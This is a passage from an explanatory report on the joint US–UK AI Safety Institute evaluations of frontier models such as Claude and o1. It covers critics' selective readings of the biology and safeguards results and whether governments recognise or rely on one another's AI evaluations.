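
The group's reading of the safeguards results is close to the institutes' own conclusion, but its reading of the biology results is more selective. The group focused on the sequence questions, where Claude could match and sometimes beat experts, and argued that this skill could help someone manipulate a pathogen. It did not mention that Claude did significantly worse than experts on cloning, laboratory procedures and scientific figures. Citing only those three categories could just as easily have made Claude look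 harmless.

The word "failing" also implies a pass mark, which the institutes had not set. The group's broader argument does not need one, since dangerous abilities are more worrying when the safeguards are weak. But the institutes showed only that the safeguards were weak. US AISI had not tested Claude for dangerous biological abilities, and UK AISI had not disclosed whether Claude had them.

Other readers were more interested in the cooperation than in the scores. Thurnherr and colleagues cite the joint tests as a precedent for similar work between the UK and the EU. They also describe the UK's tests with Japan and Singapore as pre-deployment evaluations, although the models named in the published exercises were already public when tested.

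In their defence, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes never presented the tests as certificates. They describe the o1 project as a joint exercise in safety research and testing, and UK AISI called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" when it had only begun joint testing with the US. The institutes had limited access to each model and planned longer tests of Claude after its release. They were building methods, and they described them in enough detail for others to criticise.

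This is a good answer to anyone who expected a verdict on whether the models were safe, but a less convincing defense of the gaps. People improve methods by finding each other's mistakes, and outsiders can't do that with an unpublished biology test or a cyber score that has two values.

### Do governments rely on one another's tests?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often governments base decisions on each other's evaluations. The existing work is mostly proposals and surveys of what countries are able to do.

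Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that UK AISI and the EU's AI Office could formally recognise each other's results. As of March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models but was not a regulator. The AI Office was responsible for supporting and monitoring compliance with the EU's AI Act, but had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. The researchers thought UK AISI's progress on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests could help both the AI Office and companies that had to show they were complying with the Act.

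But they also recommend that each body keep its most sensitive pre-release tests to itself, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A regulator would then be least likely to receive the results it needed most. Published results might not be enough either. The Network's guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible, but nobody outside UK AISI can reproduce a score on its private tasks.

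Many countries would struggle to replace foreign results with their own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from frontier AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions and organisation but were weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The report doesn't measure how much countries rely on foreign results, but a country that can't test frontier models itself must use another's results or do without. The report proposes that countries begin by exchanging methods and only gradually explore recognising each other's results.

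*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations could make different countries' rules more compatible. Governments have not yet agreed on such evaluations. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the current efforts as a "cacophony", with a G7 project led by Japan, the EU's AI Act, a United Nations panel and an American system that has been partly classified since June 2026.

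Even within the Network, members have no guarantee of seeing each other's findings. Thurnherr reports that at their first meeting in 2024, members promised to share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each institute decide whether to share its own.
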